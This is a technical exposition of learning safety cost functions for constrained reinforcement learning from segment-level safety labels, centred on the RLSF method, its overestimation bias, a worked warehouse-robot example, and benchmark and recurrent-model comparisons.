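Multiple-instance researchers were giving each object the label of its bag long before RLSF. *Multi Instance Learning For Unbalanced Data* (2018) calls this the Single Instance method. *Supervised Versus Multiple Instance Learning* (Ray and Craven, 2005) compared ordinary learners with versions adapted to bags. Some adapted versions consistently beat their ordinary counterparts, but in several domains an ordinary learner beat every multiple-instance algorithm tested. Copying labels can therefore compete with multiple-instance algorithms in practice, even though it misstates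 the labelling rule.

Copying labels also has some theoretical support. Blum and Kalai's *A Note on Learning from Multiple-Instance Examples* shows that learning from bags reduces to learning from single items with one-sided random noise, where only items of one class can carry wrong labels. Copied labels are one-sided too, since only safe states receive wrong ones. But random noise gives every safe item the same chance of a wrong label. In the warehouse, that chance is zero for the dock, 30 in 100 for the aisle and 30 in 50 for the ramp. The result therefore doesn't cover the ramp, which is misclassified because most of its labels are wrong.

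### An upper bound on the exact loss

Chirra and colleagues justify the substitution by proving that the new loss is never smaller than the exact one. A segment of two states shows why. The exact loss uses $1-p_1p_2$ and the copied-label loss uses $(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$, and the difference between them is

$$(1-p_1p_2)-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)=p_1+p_2-2p_1p_2=p_1(1-p_2)+p_2(1-p_1)$$

Neither product on the right can be negative, so the exact probability is at least as large as its replacement. The negative logarithm reverses the order, so the copied-label loss is at least as large as the exact loss for every unsafe segment. The two losses are equal for safe segments, which makes the copied-label loss an upper bound on the exact loss for any set of labels.

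The difference is the probability that exactly one of the two states is unsafe. The any-unsafe-state rule counts that case as unsafe, but the substitution leaves it out. In longer segments, the substitution leaves out every case that mixes safe and unsafe states. Chirra and colleagues prove the general bound with the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, but it also follows because at least one state is unsafe whenever all of them are.

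The copied-label loss can be much larger than the exact loss. Suppose an unsafe segment consists of the aisle, with an estimated 0.9 probability of being safe, and the edge, with 0.1. These are sensible estimates, and they give the unsafe label a probability of 0.91 and an exact loss of 0.09. The copied-label loss is $-\log(0.1\times0.9)=2.41$, almost all of it a penalty for treating the aisle as safe.

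The bound guarantees that the exact loss is no higher than the copied-label loss, so a copied-label loss near zero would mean that the fitted probabilities explain the labels well. But the copied-label loss can't get near zero if some state often appears in both safe and unsafe segments, because no single probability fits both labels. Even with the bound, the probabilities that minimise one loss may be far from those that minimise the other.

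### The optimum is a share of visits

Because each state has its own term, the learner can minimise the loss one state at a time. Suppose a state has $n_g$ visits in safe segments and $n_b$ visits in unsafe ones. Its part of the loss is

$$\ell(p)=-n_g\log p-n_b\log(1-p)$$

The derivative is $-n_g/p+n_b/(1-p)$, and setting it to zero gives

$$p^*=\frac{n_g}{n_g+n_b}$$

The second derivative is positive, so this is the minimum. The estimated probability that a state is safe is the share of its visits that fall in safe segments. With RLSF's cutoff at one half, a state receives cost 1 if it has more visits in unsafe segments than in safe ones. The majority vote that got the ramp wrong is therefore the exact solution of this loss. For the 100 warehouse segments, the solution is:

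| State | Visits in safe segments | Visits in unsafe segments | $p^*$ | Inferred cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aisle | 70 | 30 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| dock | 50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| ramp | 20 | 30 | 0.40 | 1 | 0 |
| edge | 0 | 30 | 0.00 | 1 | 1 |

At these values, the copied-label loss is 94.7 and the exact loss is 43.3, so the bound holds. But a bound of 94.7 is weak, because a model that gave every segment an even chance of being safe would have an exact loss of 69.3. The true costs have an exact loss of zero but an infinite copied-label loss, because they make the aisle and the ramp certainly safe and both states occur in segments labeled unsafe.

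The cutoff weakens the link further. Once it gives the ramp a cost of 1, the cost function contradicts the safe labels on the 20 aisle-and-ramp segments. The bound applies to the probabilities, not to the costs the solver uses.

The edge never appears in a safe segment, so its estimate is 0 and it always receives a cost. The same holds for any unsafe state if the labels are correct and the classifier reaches the optimum. The only errors are then costs assigned to safe states, and their extent depends on how often the policy visits states like the ramp.

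In the slides for their conference talk, Chirra and colleagues say that copying assumes each safe state receives a safe label at least once. They note that only single-state segments guarantee this, though the method works for longer ones in practice. The ramp receives twenty safe labels and still ends up with a cost. One safe label places a state above the edge, but the cutoff at one half requires at least as many safe labels as unsafe ones.

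One remedy is to give safe labels more weight. Ray and Craven found that a high penalty on false positives (here, safe states marked unsafe) can improve an ordinary learner on this kind of data. If every safe label counts double in the warehouse, the ramp's safe share rises to 40 out of 70, or 0.57, and its cost becomes 0. The edge stays at 0.

The formula counts visits rather than segments, so the ramp's estimated cost would also reach 0.57 if the robot spent two steps on it in each safe segment and one step in each unsafe segment. A different policy can therefore produce a different cost for the same ramp, even with the same evaluator.

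The copied-label loss does better on the two harder versions of the warehouse data. If the evaluator marks one of the 30 unsafe segments as safe, the edge's estimate is 1/30, the same as under the exact likelihood, and its cost is still 1. Without the 20 aisle-and-ramp segments, the ramp's share is 0 out of 30, so both the ramp and the edge receive a cost. This is the most cautious of the three cost functions that fit those 80 labels.

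A real robot has continuous states and rarely visits the same one twice, so a table of counts is useless. RLSF uses a neural network for $p(s,a)$ instead. The network's output approximates the share of safe labels among similar states, and which states count as similar depends on the network and its training.

### The training loop

RLSF learns the cost function and the policy together. Its settings are the cost threshold $c_{\max}$, the segment length $k$, and the novelty criterion $e$. Each round has seven steps.

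1. The current policy acts in the simulator for a fixed number of trajectories.
2. The algorithm picks out the novel trajectories, which contain at least $e$ states that have no feedback yet.
3. The evaluator watches each of these in full and then labels it segment by segment.
4. The algorithm stores every state of a segment in a buffer, together with a copy of the segment's label.
5. The classifier trains on random batches of states from the buffer, using the copied-label loss. The segments themselves play no further part.
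6. The classifier assigns a cost of 0 or 1 to every state from step 1, including those in trajectories that the evaluator never saw.
7. PPO-Lagrangian updates the policy with the recorded rewards and the inferred costs.

Step 2 requires a way to count continuous states. RLSF multiplies the state by a fixed random matrix and keeps only the signs of the result, a technique called SimHash. States that point in similar directions then share a code, and the algorithm counts codes. A state is novel if its code has a count of zero. (The paper's pseudocode prints the condition as a count above zero, which would select familiar states. The text gives the intended meaning.)

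This selection rule needs no fixed labelling budget, since the number of novel trajectories falls as the policy settles. In one comparison over three runs, Chirra and colleagues found that it chose about 1,950 trajectories and did better than all the competing rules, which had a budget of 2,000. One of those rules picks the trajectories on which the classifier is least certain. They also found the classifier less accurate on novel trajectories than on familiar ones, and the rule relies on this difference.

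The loop can also preserve a mistake when the classifier gives too high a cost to some region, because the policy then avoids that region and gathers no feedback that could correct the error. If the cost is too low, the policy goes there and receives unsafe labels that correct it. Chirra and colleagues give this asymmetry, along with forgetting, as a likely reason the policy became too cautious when they shrank the buffer to 100,000 states, about two rounds of data.

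In the warehouse, ten more safe aisle-and-ramp segments would correct the mistake by raising the ramp's share of safe labels to 30 out of 60, which is no longer below one half. But PPO-Lagrangian now penalises the ramp, so the robot stops climbing it. Even if the robot did climb it, the ramp is no longer a novel state, and trajectories with only familiar states never reach the evaluator. The effect should be weaker in a continuous task with fine codes, because new states keep turning up. Still, the rule selects for states that have no labels, so it misses states like the ramp that have labels but need more safe ones.

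### Benchmark and driving results

Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on eleven benchmark tasks and three driving scenarios, using scripted labels and six random seeds per task. The Point and Car in the task names are simulated robots.

| Tasks | What makes a state unsafe | Steps per label | Trajectories labelled per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle, Car Circle | position outside two boundaries | 500 | 890 to 1,063 |
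| Blocked Swimmer, Biased Pendulum | position past a line | 1,000 | 647 to 3,939 |
| HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d | speed above half the maximum of an unconstrained agent | 1,000 | 1,925 to 4,170 |
| Point and Car, Goal and Push | contact with an obstacle | 1 | 3,368 to 7,892 |
| Driver (three scenarios) | speeding, leaving the road, driving backwards, closeness to other cars | 1 | 2,912 to 6,242 |

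Only the first seven tasks test label copying. In the other seven, each label covers a single state, so the copied-label loss equals the exact loss. Chirra and colleagues used single-state labels for Goal and Push because contact with the small obstacles is brief, and for the Driver scenarios because an untrained driver is so unsafe that every long segment would be labelled unsafe. Labelling single states takes many more labels. A run of Point Circle needed about 890, while a run of Point Goal, with 7,892 trajectories of 1,000 steps, needed about 7.9 million.

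The reference is PPO-Lagrangian with the true cost function, which shows what the solver can achieve when it doesn't have to infer costs. RLSF was also compared with two baselines that lack access to the true costs. Self-imitation learning (SIM) labels a trajectory good if it earns a high reward and stays within the cost limit, then trains the policy to resemble the good trajectories and differ from the bad ones. Safe Distribution Matching, which Chirra and colleagues built for the comparison, labels trajectories by cost alone and treats reward as a separate objective.

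| Task | RLSF return (mean) | Reference return (best run) | RLSF as share of reference | RLSF cost (limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,783 | 2,947 | 94% | 0.05% of steps (0) |
| Point Goal | 24.7 | 26.2 | 94% | 35.1 (40) |
| Car Goal | 24.3 | 27.4 | 89% | 41.3 (40) |
| Point Push | 2.7 | 6.0 | 45% | 30.5 (35) |
| Car Push | 1.5 | 3.1 | 50% | 27.7 (35) |

Chirra and colleagues report that RLSF came within about 80 percent of the reference in 7 of the 11 tasks. The comparison puts RLSF at a disadvantage because its figure is an average, while the reference figure is the best of several runs. An average over the reference runs would be lower, though the paper's figures don't show by how much. In a later retest by Low and colleagues that compares averages for both methods, RLSF earned 41.9 on Point Circle and 2,469 on HalfCheetah, against 46.6 and 3,008 for PPO-Lagrangian with the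 true costs.

Results on the two Push tasks fall far short of the reference even though every state had its own correct label, so copying can't be the cause there. The classifier may still make mistakes on states it has not seen, the policy may settle on cautious behaviour early, or the best reference run may have been lucky.

RLSF generally did better than the two baselines. On Walker2d, the baselines had returns of 2,196 and 993, and the one with the higher return broke the speed limit in 1.6 percent of steps. On Point Push, one baseline had a higher return than RLSF, 3.6 against 2.7, but its cost of 45.4 was well over the limit of 35. Chirra and colleagues say they gave the baselines an advantage by labelling every trajectory, roughly ten thousand per run. This was an advantage in the seven tasks with one label per trajectory. In Goal and Push, however, the baselines received only one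 label per trajectory, for whether its total cost was within the limit, while RLSF received 1,000 labels for each trajectory it showed the evaluator.

In the three driving scenarios, a car must get past a blocked road, change lanes, or overtake on a road with oncoming traffic. The reward includes a penalty of 100 for a collision and smaller ones for leaving the road or driving backwards. An agent trained on this reward alone still committed far more violations than RLSF, whose violation rate was close to that of PPO-Lagrangian with the true costs. This shows that the training loop works with a cost that depends on several variables at once, but these experiments again used a label for every state.

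The evidence for copied labels themselves therefore comes from seven tasks in which a single quantity, position or speed, determines whether a state is unsafe. A network can learn such a boundary from very noisy labels because errors on individual states average out on each side of it. The loop probably helps too, because once the policy produces fully safe trajectories, each one adds 500 or 1,000 correct safe labels to the buffer. A task in which the robot has to pass through harmless states like the ramp for most of its way to danger would be a harder test.

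### Moving the learned cost to another robot

A cost function that depends on the robot's surroundings rather than its body should still apply when the robot changes. Chirra and colleagues tested this by learning a cost function with the Point robot and using it to train Doggo, a four-legged robot that is much harder to control. They removed the robot's acceleration and velocity from the cost function's input and kept the distance readings for goals, boundaries and obstacles. They then froze the cost function and trained Doggo from scratch, with no further feedback.

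| Task | Measure | True cost function | Cost function learned with Point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doggo Circle | return | 2.69 ± 0.24 | 2.00 ± 0.27 |
| Doggo Circle | violations, share of steps | 0.63% ± 0.09 | 0.18% ± 0.05 |
| Doggo Goal | return | 1.45 ± 0.06 | 1.20 ± 0.26 |
| Doggo Goal | total cost (limit 40) | 40.9 ± 4.8 | 37.3 ± 6.8 |

They call the results comparable, based on three runs per entry. On the Circle task, the transferred cost function led to fewer violations and a lower return, as one would expect if it marks some safe states as unsafe. On the Goal task, the differences are too small to interpret with three runs.

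Doggo also did poorly on Goal with the true costs. Its return was 1.45, while the Point robot earned about 26 in its best run on its version of the task. An agent that makes so little progress reaches only some of the states a capable one would, so the experiment only partly tests the transferred cost function. The method is also limited to dangers in the robot's surroundings. It can't transfer the speed limits on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, because they depend on readings that the transfer has to remove.

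## Why safe states get blamed, and by how much

With correct labels, the copied-label loss assigns a cost to every unsafe state and also to some safe ones, like the ramp. The inferred cost of a policy can therefore exceed its true cost but never fall below it. Chirra and colleagues call the excess an overestimation bias.

### The excess cost of a policy

Their Proposition 3 gives the size of the bias. Let $c$ be the true cost function and $\hat c$ the inferred one, and let $n_g$ and $n_b$ be a state's visits in safe and unsafe segments of the feedback. For any fixed policy $\pi$,

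$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \hat c(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\text{number of steps in safe states with } n_b>n_g\big]$$

The proof compares the inferred cost with the true cost at each step of an episode. On an unsafe step both are 1, so they cancel. On a safe step the true cost is 0, and the inferred cost is 1 exactly when $n_b>n_g$.

The counts come from feedback on earlier policies, while the expectation is over the policy being evaluated, so the same cost function can have no bias for one policy and a large bias for another. In the warehouse, the ramp is the only safe state with more unsafe visits than safe ones (30 against 20), so the inferred cost exceeds the true cost by the number of steps per episode that the robot spends on the ramp. If each of the 100 labelled segments is one episode, the robot climbed the ramp in 50 of them and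 drove along the edge in 30. Its true cost was 0.3 per episode and its inferred cost was 0.8.

Suppose the robot now has a choice of three routes, each of which earns a different reward:

| Route | States visited | Reward | True cost | Inferred cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wait at the dock for a delivery | aisle, dock | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| fetch goods from the top of the ramp | aisle, ramp | 10 | 0 | 1 |
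| fetch goods from the far end of the platform | aisle, ramp, edge | 12 | 1 | 2 |

With a threshold of 0, the true cost function allows the dock and ramp routes, and the robot earns a reward of 10. The inferred cost function allows only the dock route, and the robot earns 4. The robot loses 6 units of reward and is no safer, because the true cost of both routes is 0.

A higher threshold allows some excess cost, but the excess grows with the time spent in the wrongly blamed state. A robot that spends 100 steps on a long ramp has an inferred cost of 100, which would exceed even a threshold of 40.

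Chirra and colleagues expect the bias to shrink with more data or shorter segments, although only single-state segments guarantee that it disappears. More data helps only if at least half of the state's visits are in safe segments in the long run. If a safe state's long-run share is 60 percent and its visits are independent, the chance that most of them were in unsafe segments is 32 percent after 5 visits and about 6 percent after 50. The ramp's share is 40 percent, so more data of the same kind makes the wrong answer more likely. The chance that the ramp is assigned no cost falls from 32 percent after 5 visits to 10 percent after 50.

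### Blame by association

The ramp gets a cost because it often shares a segment with the edge. How often this happens to a typical safe state depends on the segment length $k$. Suppose every other step in the segment is unsafe with probability $q$, independently of the rest. The segment is safe only if all $k-1$ other steps are safe, so the share of the state's visits that fall in unsafe segments is

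$$1-(1-q)^{k-1}$$

The state receives a cost once this share passes one half, which happens when $k-1$ exceeds $\log 2/(-\log(1-q))$, or roughly $0.69/q$.

| Chance that another step is unsafe, $q$ | Shortest segment at which a safe state gets a cost |
|---|---|
| 10% | 8 steps |
| 5% | 15 steps |
| 1% | 70 steps |
| 0.1% | 694 steps |

At $q=0.01$ the share is 49.5 percent for 69 steps and just over 50 percent for 70. In this model every safe state has the same share, so with enough data they all pass 50 percent at the same length. At 70 steps, every state has cost 1. Every policy then has an inferred cost equal to the length of its episodes, so no policy can meet a threshold of 0 or 40 in an episode of 500 steps. The penalty is the same everywhere, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer the aisle to the edge. If a crash ends the episode early, a constant cost per step favours crashing.

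With one label per 500-step trajectory, the model predicts this outcome whenever more than about one step in 720 is unsafe. RLSF nevertheless learned useful costs from such labels. One likely reason is that unsafe steps come in runs. Suppose 1 percent of the steps in 100 such trajectories, or 500 steps, are unsafe. If they were spread independently, about 99 percent of the trajectories would contain at least one. If they came in runs of 50, at most 10 trajectories would be unsafe, and a state that is equally common in all trajectories would have an unsafe share of at most 10 percent. Policies also become safer during training, which lowers the share further. In Point Circle, where each label covered a whole trajectory, Chirra and colleagues plotted the inferred cost against the true one and found only a slight overestimate.

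Blum and Kalai reduced the independent case to learning from single items with one-sided noise. Sabato and Tishby (2011) restate the result in *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class* and note that the computation grows only polynomially with bag size. So the labels remain useful far beyond 70 steps. At $q=0.01$ and $k=500$, a safe state with 1,000 visits still receives six or seven safe labels on average, and an unsafe state receives none if the labels are correct. RLSF's cutoff at one half discards this difference.

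*SafeMIL* (2025) avoids an absolute cutoff by comparing groups. It learns costs from trajectories known to be bad and from a larger unlabelled set. When it cuts the bad trajectories into pieces, some pieces show good behaviour but keep the bad label. The paper argues that a large enough group of pieces from bad trajectories should still have a higher average cost than a group of unlabelled ones, and the training needs only that order to be right. In the warehouse, the copied-label loss also gets the order right, with the lowest estimate at the edge, but it puts the cutoff in the wrong place.

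### States on the way to a violation

Sabato and Tishby call the independence assumption "very limiting", because the items in a bag usually belong to one structured object. The states in a trajectory are clearly dependent, since each state leads to the next. States on the way to a violation occur in unsafe segments much more often than the formula predicts.

Let $a$ be the probability that the robot goes on from a safe state to a particular danger within the same segment. If the other $k-2$ steps are unsafe with probability $q$ as before, the state's share of visits in unsafe segments is

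$$1-(1-a)(1-q)^{k-2}$$

For the ramp, $a=0.6$ because 30 of the 50 climbs continued to the edge, so the ramp gets a cost even if nothing else in the warehouse is dangerous. With $a=0.3$ and $q=0.01$, a state gets a cost at 36 steps instead of 70.

Recovery steps get blamed too. If the robot can back away from the edge only after being on it, every segment that contains both is unsafe, and backing away gets as much blame per step as staying. In this case the labels don't determine how to divide the blame between the two, so copying is not the only reason safe states get blamed.

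Automatic stops produce the same pattern. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) considers episodes that a safety monitor halts when it detects a violation. The stop shows where the violation happened but not which earlier actions led to it. If a learner copied the stop label to the whole episode, then among safe states, those just before the stop would have the highest unsafe shares, because they rarely occur in episodes that end normally.

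Some of those earlier actions may deserve blame. If a car approaches a junction too fast to stop, the decisive error comes before it crosses the line. The unsafe share can be read as an estimate of risk, the probability that a segment passing through this state contains a violation. But that risk depends on the policies that collected the data, and the ramp is harmless to a robot that turns back at the top. PPO-Lagrangian already learns to predict the current policy's future cost and uses the prediction to discourage actions that lead to danger. A cost on the approach state adds a second penalty, which remains after the policy has learned to avoid the danger.

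### When a policy that looks safe is safe

Because the bias is never negative, Chirra and colleagues conclude that any policy that meets the threshold under the inferred cost also meets it under the true cost. If the inferred cost of every state is at least as high as its true cost, then any policy's total inferred cost is at least as high as its total true cost. This corollary would let a designer trust a learned cost function without knowing the size of its bias.

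The argument fails if any unsafe state that the policy visits has an inferred cost of 0. With both kinds of error, the difference becomes

$$\text{inferred cost}-\text{true cost}=(\text{steps in safe states with cost }1)-(\text{steps in unsafe states with cost }0)$$

The two terms can cancel. Suppose the cost function assigns a cost of 1 to the ramp and 0 to the edge. The edge route then has an inferred cost of 1, which equals its true cost. But if the robot reaches the edge by lift, the inferred cost is 0 and the true cost is still 1. The corollary therefore depends on the conditions that rule out the second term.

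The labels have to be correct. The edge occurs in 30 segments, and if the evaluator marks 15 of them safe, the edge's share reaches one half and its cost becomes 0. Random lapses are not a serious threat, because they would have to affect at least half of the visits, but systematic lapses are. For example, if a rack hides one stretch of the edge from the camera, the evaluator marks every visit to that stretch as safe, and more data does not help.

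A different labelling rule has the same effect as wrong labels. When Low and colleagues retested RLSF, they labelled each trajectory at regular checkpoints and called it safe if its total cost so far was below 25. Up to 24 unsafe steps could therefore receive safe labels. On one of the two Car Circle tasks, RLSF's policies had an average true cost of 33.8, above the limit of 25, while PPO-Lagrangian with the true costs averaged 23.5. On Hopper, where the limit was 50, RLSF averaged 52.7. RLSF's standard deviations were 41.7 and 71.0, so a few bad runs probably account for most of the excess. These results don't refute the corollary, because the labels didn't meet its first condition.

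The feedback also has to cover every state. For a state with no visits, $n_g/(n_g+n_b)$ is zero divided by zero, and the cost is whatever the network happens to output. RLSF looks for unlabelled states, but it sends a trajectory to the evaluator only if the trajectory contains at least $e$ novel states, so a new hazard that lasts fewer than $e$ steps can go unlabelled. It also judges novelty by counting states without their actions, because including actions made performance worse. If a robot turns sharply towards a worker for the first time in an aisle where it has often driven straight, its state still counts as familiar.

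Finally, the proof treats the cost function as a table with a separate entry for each state. A neural network generalises between similar states, so it can treat an unsafe state as safe if safe segments through nearby states outnumber the unsafe ones. Suppose the network cannot distinguish the edge from a lane slightly further in, which the robot used in 40 safe segments. The pooled share of safe segments is then 40 out of 70, or 0.57, so both the edge and the lane get a cost of 0. The risk of this error is greatest for narrow hazards surrounded by safe areas that the robot visits often.

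A perfect cost function prevents violations only if the solver satisfies the constraint. In Point Circle, with a threshold of 0, RLSF's policies were outside the boundaries in 1.9 percent of steps, or about 9 or 10 steps per episode. The best PPO-Lagrangian run with the true costs was still outside in 0.4 percent, or 2 steps, so at least some violations come from the solver. The rates alone do not show whether the rest of RLSF's violations came from unsafe states with no cost or from a policy that also broke the inferred constraint.

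### How training preserves the error

So far the feedback has been fixed, but RLSF collects more as it trains. Costs that are too high tend to persist because the robot avoids those states and gets few new labels there, while costs that are too low can be corrected as the robot visits. Suppose the evaluator missed the violation in 18 of the 30 edge segments, leaving 18 safe labels and 12 unsafe ones. The edge's cost is then 0, and the robot takes the edge route because it has the highest reward. After seven more trips with correct labels, the edge has 19 unsafe labels to 18 safe ones, which restores its cost.

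Under RLSF's selection rule, though, the evaluator would never see those seven trips, because they contain no novel states. An underestimated cost is corrected only if the robot also encounters novel states along the way.

The ramp can also be cleared, depending on how the solver raises its penalty. If PPO-Lagrangian's weight on the inferred cost is $w$, the three routes are worth 4 for the dock, $10-w$ for the ramp and $12-2w$ for the edge. A robot that always takes the best route uses the edge until $w=2$, the ramp until $w=6$, and the dock after that. While $w$ is between 2 and 6, it climbs the ramp without going to the edge, and ten safe labels from these trips would clear the ramp. It would take more if the earlier trips to the edge added unsafe labels. Once the ramp is cleared, its cost disappears and the robot can keep using it.

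This requires the evaluator to see the trips, which contain no novel states. It also requires a middle phase in which the robot takes the ramp route. That phase exists only if the ramp route's reward is above the midpoint of the other two routes' rewards. If the ramp route earned 7 instead of 10, the robot would switch straight from the edge to the dock at $w=4$, because the ramp route would be worth only 3 there.

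The experimental evidence for the loop is the buffer test by Chirra and colleagues, in which a small buffer made the policy too cautious. They suspect that forgetting and the loop together caused this, as could happen in the warehouse. If the 20 safe aisle-and-ramp segments are the oldest data, a small buffer drops them first, and the safe share of segments that include the ramp falls from 20 out of 50 to 0 out of 30. The robot then avoids the ramp, so it doesn't collect new safe segments to replace the lost ones.

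Forgetting alone could also make a policy too bold. Once the robot has stopped using the edge, a small buffer eventually drops the edge's unsafe labels too, and the network may start to treat the edge as safe. The robot would then return and receive new unsafe labels, which would correct the error. Excess caution lasts longer because the robot avoids the states that could correct it, and the observed shift towards caution fits this asymmetry. But the test varied only the size of the buffer, so it does not separate the effect of forgetting from that of the asymmetry. A direct test would give the evaluator some trajectories through states that the policy avoids and measure whether the costs it assigns to those states fall.

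### What the extra caution costs

Unnecessary caution can seem worthwhile, because a false alarm reduces reward while a missed danger can cause an accident. The retest by Low and colleagues, which set a limit of 25 on the true cost and averaged over eight random seeds, gives some idea of how much reward is lost.

| Task | RLSF cost | Cost with known cost function | RLSF reward | Reward with known cost function | RLSF share of reward |
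|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle 1 | 1.6 | 21.5 | 41.9 | 46.6 | 90% |
| Point Circle 2 | 2.6 | 29.1 | 39.9 | 41.7 | 96% |
| Car Circle 1 | 33.8 | 23.5 | 14.3 | 18.3 | 78% |
| Car Circle 2 | 20.2 | 28.3 | 13.7 | 16.2 | 85% |
| Ant | 5.8 | 14.4 | 2,221 | 3,313 | 67% |
| HalfCheetah | 0.5 | 2.1 | 2,469 | 3,008 | 82% |
| Hopper | 20.4 | 29.1 | 1,578 | 1,046 | 151% |
| Walker2d | 0.3 | 10.3 | 2,798 | 2,682 | 104% |

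On five of the eight tasks, RLSF's cost was less than a quarter of the limit. The resulting loss of reward ranged from none on Walker2d to a third on Ant. With the limit raised to 50, RLSF's cost on Ant was still only 4.4, and its reward fell to 1,737, while PPO-Lagrangian with the true costs reached 3,239.

The checkpoint labels also complicate this comparison. Once a trajectory had reached the limit, every later checkpoint was labeled unsafe, so harmless late steps could be blamed for much earlier violations. The caution in the table therefore isn't a clean measure of the bias under the any-unsafe-state rule. In the original experiments, which used that rule, Chirra and colleagues point to Car Circle as a case of high bias. RLSF's average return there was 9.4, compared with 14.3 for the best run with known costs. RLSF's violation rate was slightly lower, at 0.54 percent of steps compared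 with 0.84.

Caution makes most sense when evidence is missing. In the 80-segment data, the ramp has no safe labels and may be dangerous, so it is reasonable to avoid it until someone checks. In the full data, the ramp has 20 safe labels. Even if the evaluator missed 20 percent of violations at random, an unsafe ramp would have only about a one in 100 trillion chance of getting all 20. Putting a cost on the ramp then does not protect against uncertainty, but the copied-label loss assigns the same cost in both cases.

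Avoiding a safe state can also make the robot less safe, because the robot has to do something else. If it must avoid the ramp and a new lift offers another way up, it may take the lift, where it has no feedback. The cost function's output for the lift states is a guess, and the corollary does not cover them.

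## Fitting costs when the label depends on everything that happened so far

The exact likelihood and the copied-label loss both give a state one fixed cost, whatever the agent did before. A fixed cost is enough when a single bad state makes a trajectory unsafe. It fails when a car may leave its lane briefly to avoid a pothole but may not spend half the journey outside it. The off-lane steps look alike, so an acceptable trip differs from an unacceptable one only in how many it contains.

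### One cost per state and an unknown limit

Suppose the evaluator in the warehouse accepts a trajectory with up to two steps on the platform edge and rejects it at the third. This is the accumulated-cost rule with $b=2$, and the learner doesn't know $b$. Of 100 trajectories, 50 contain two edge steps and are labeled safe, and 50 contain three and are labeled unsafe.

With a single probability $e$ that the edge is safe, the exact loss is $-100\log e-50\log(1-e^3)$, which is smallest at $e^3=0.4$, or $e\approx 0.74$. Because this is above one half, the edge gets cost 0 and the robot may stay there indefinitely. In the copied-label loss, 100 edge visits are labelled safe and 150 unsafe, so the edge gets cost 1, and under a threshold of 0 the robot may never touch it. Neither result matches the evaluator's rule, which allows two edge steps but not three. No other value of $e$ would help much,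 because the predicted probability of a safe label falls smoothly with each edge step (0.74, 0.54, 0.40) instead of staying at 1 for two steps and then dropping to 0.

A cost of 1 per edge step would work if someone supplied the threshold of 2. The obvious fix is to learn the threshold along with the costs, as Low and colleagues did in a baseline for TraCeS. One network gives each state a non-negative cost, a parameter $\hat b$ estimates the threshold, and a logistic function turns the difference between $\hat b$ and the total cost into the probability of a safe label. Low and colleagues warn that many pairs of costs and thresholds fit the labels equally well, since adding the same constant to the total cost and to $\hat b$ leaves this probability unchanged. They suspect that this ambiguity made the baseline erratic. Such a shift is harmless by itself if all episodes have the same length,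 because the average cost and the limit rise together and the solver faces the same constraint.

Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, identify a more damaging problem, which is that a model can sort every trajectory correctly and still get the average total cost wrong, and a CMDP limits the average. They learn a cost for each state from safety labels and comparisons between trajectories, and they fix the threshold at 0, so safe trajectories should have totals of 0 or less. Suppose the limit is 25 off-lane steps, nine trajectories have none, and one has 500. The true average is 50, twice the limit. A model that scores the nine at −3 and the tenth at +3 reproduces every label with 95 percent confidence, but its average is −2.4, which is below the threshold, so the solver accepts the policy.

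Real costs often have long tails of this kind, because one collision tends to lead to another. Li and colleagues therefore train unsafe trajectories to score above a margin $\delta$ instead of just above 0, and prove that this gives the learned costs a heavier tail. In the example, the tenth trajectory would have to score more than 27 before the average rose above 0. A safe-or-unsafe label doesn't indicate how large the margin should be.

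### A cost model with a memory

Instead of using the average cost, Low and Kumar asked for a policy that produces safe trajectories at least a given share of the time, which labels measure directly. They also dropped the assumption that the cost depends only on the current state. Designers often leave something out of the state description, and then two situations that look identical to the learner can differ in how dangerous they are.

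The safety model is a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of the past from each step to the next. At every step it takes the state and the summary and outputs the logarithm of a probability of being safe. The sum of these logarithms is the log-probability that the whole trajectory is safe, so a single strongly negative value is enough to make the model predict "unsafe". Summing the logarithms is equivalent to taking the product in the exact likelihood, except that a state's factor can now depend on what came before it.

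The tests used constraints that a memoryless cost cannot express. In one, a simulated robot's average speed over the last 50 steps had to stay below a limit. In another, the robot could spend at most 15 percent of the last 20 steps, or three steps, outside a safety zone. For each of nine tasks, Low and Kumar collected about 400,000 trajectories from an agent that trained without any constraint, and a script labelled the trajectories and many segments within them. The safety models were about 97 to 99 percent accurate.

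They set the target at 90 percent safe trajectories and trained a policy that also received the summary. It reached a safe solution with good reward on the seven tasks shown in the main results. A version whose policy and value estimates lacked the summary did worse on three of the seven, though it was still decent on nearly all of them, probably because the current state often reveals something about the recent past. The main weakness is that the method used hundreds of thousands of labelled trajectories, which a script can easily provide but a human evaluator can't.

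### Violations that later behaviour cannot undo

TraCeS, which Low and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, keeps the recurrent model and the product but collects its labels during training. It assumes that once a trajectory violates the constraint, it stays in violation. Crashing, entering a forbidden area and using up a fixed allowance all satisfy this assumption. A limit on average speed since the start of a journey does not, because a driver who begins too fast can bring the average down again.

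Under this assumption a label can apply to any prefix. If the prefix up to step 20 is safe and the prefix up to step 40 is unsafe, the first violation came somewhere in steps 21 to 40. Let $N_t$ be the estimated probability that no violation has occurred by step $t$, with $N_0=1$. The violation credit of step $t$ is the factor by which that step changes the estimate:

$$\rho_t=\frac{N_t}{N_{t-1}}\qquad\text{so that}\qquad N_T=\rho_1\,\rho_2\cdots\rho_T$$

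The product telescopes because each $N_t$ in a numerator cancels with the same term in the next denominator, leaving only $N_T$. This identity holds for any positive numbers. Requiring every $\rho_t$ to lie between 0 and 1 adds the assumption about violations, since the estimate can then fall but never rise.

The warehouse rule of at most two edge steps shows how the credits work. Suppose the estimator gives a robot that takes three edge steps these values:

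| Step | State | $N_t$ | Credit $\rho_t$ | $-\log\rho_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | aisle | 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.010 |
| 2 | ramp | 0.98 | 0.990 | 0.010 |
| 3 | edge | 0.95 | 0.969 | 0.031 |
| 4 | edge | 0.80 | 0.842 | 0.172 |
| 5 | edge | 0.01 | 0.013 | 4.382 |

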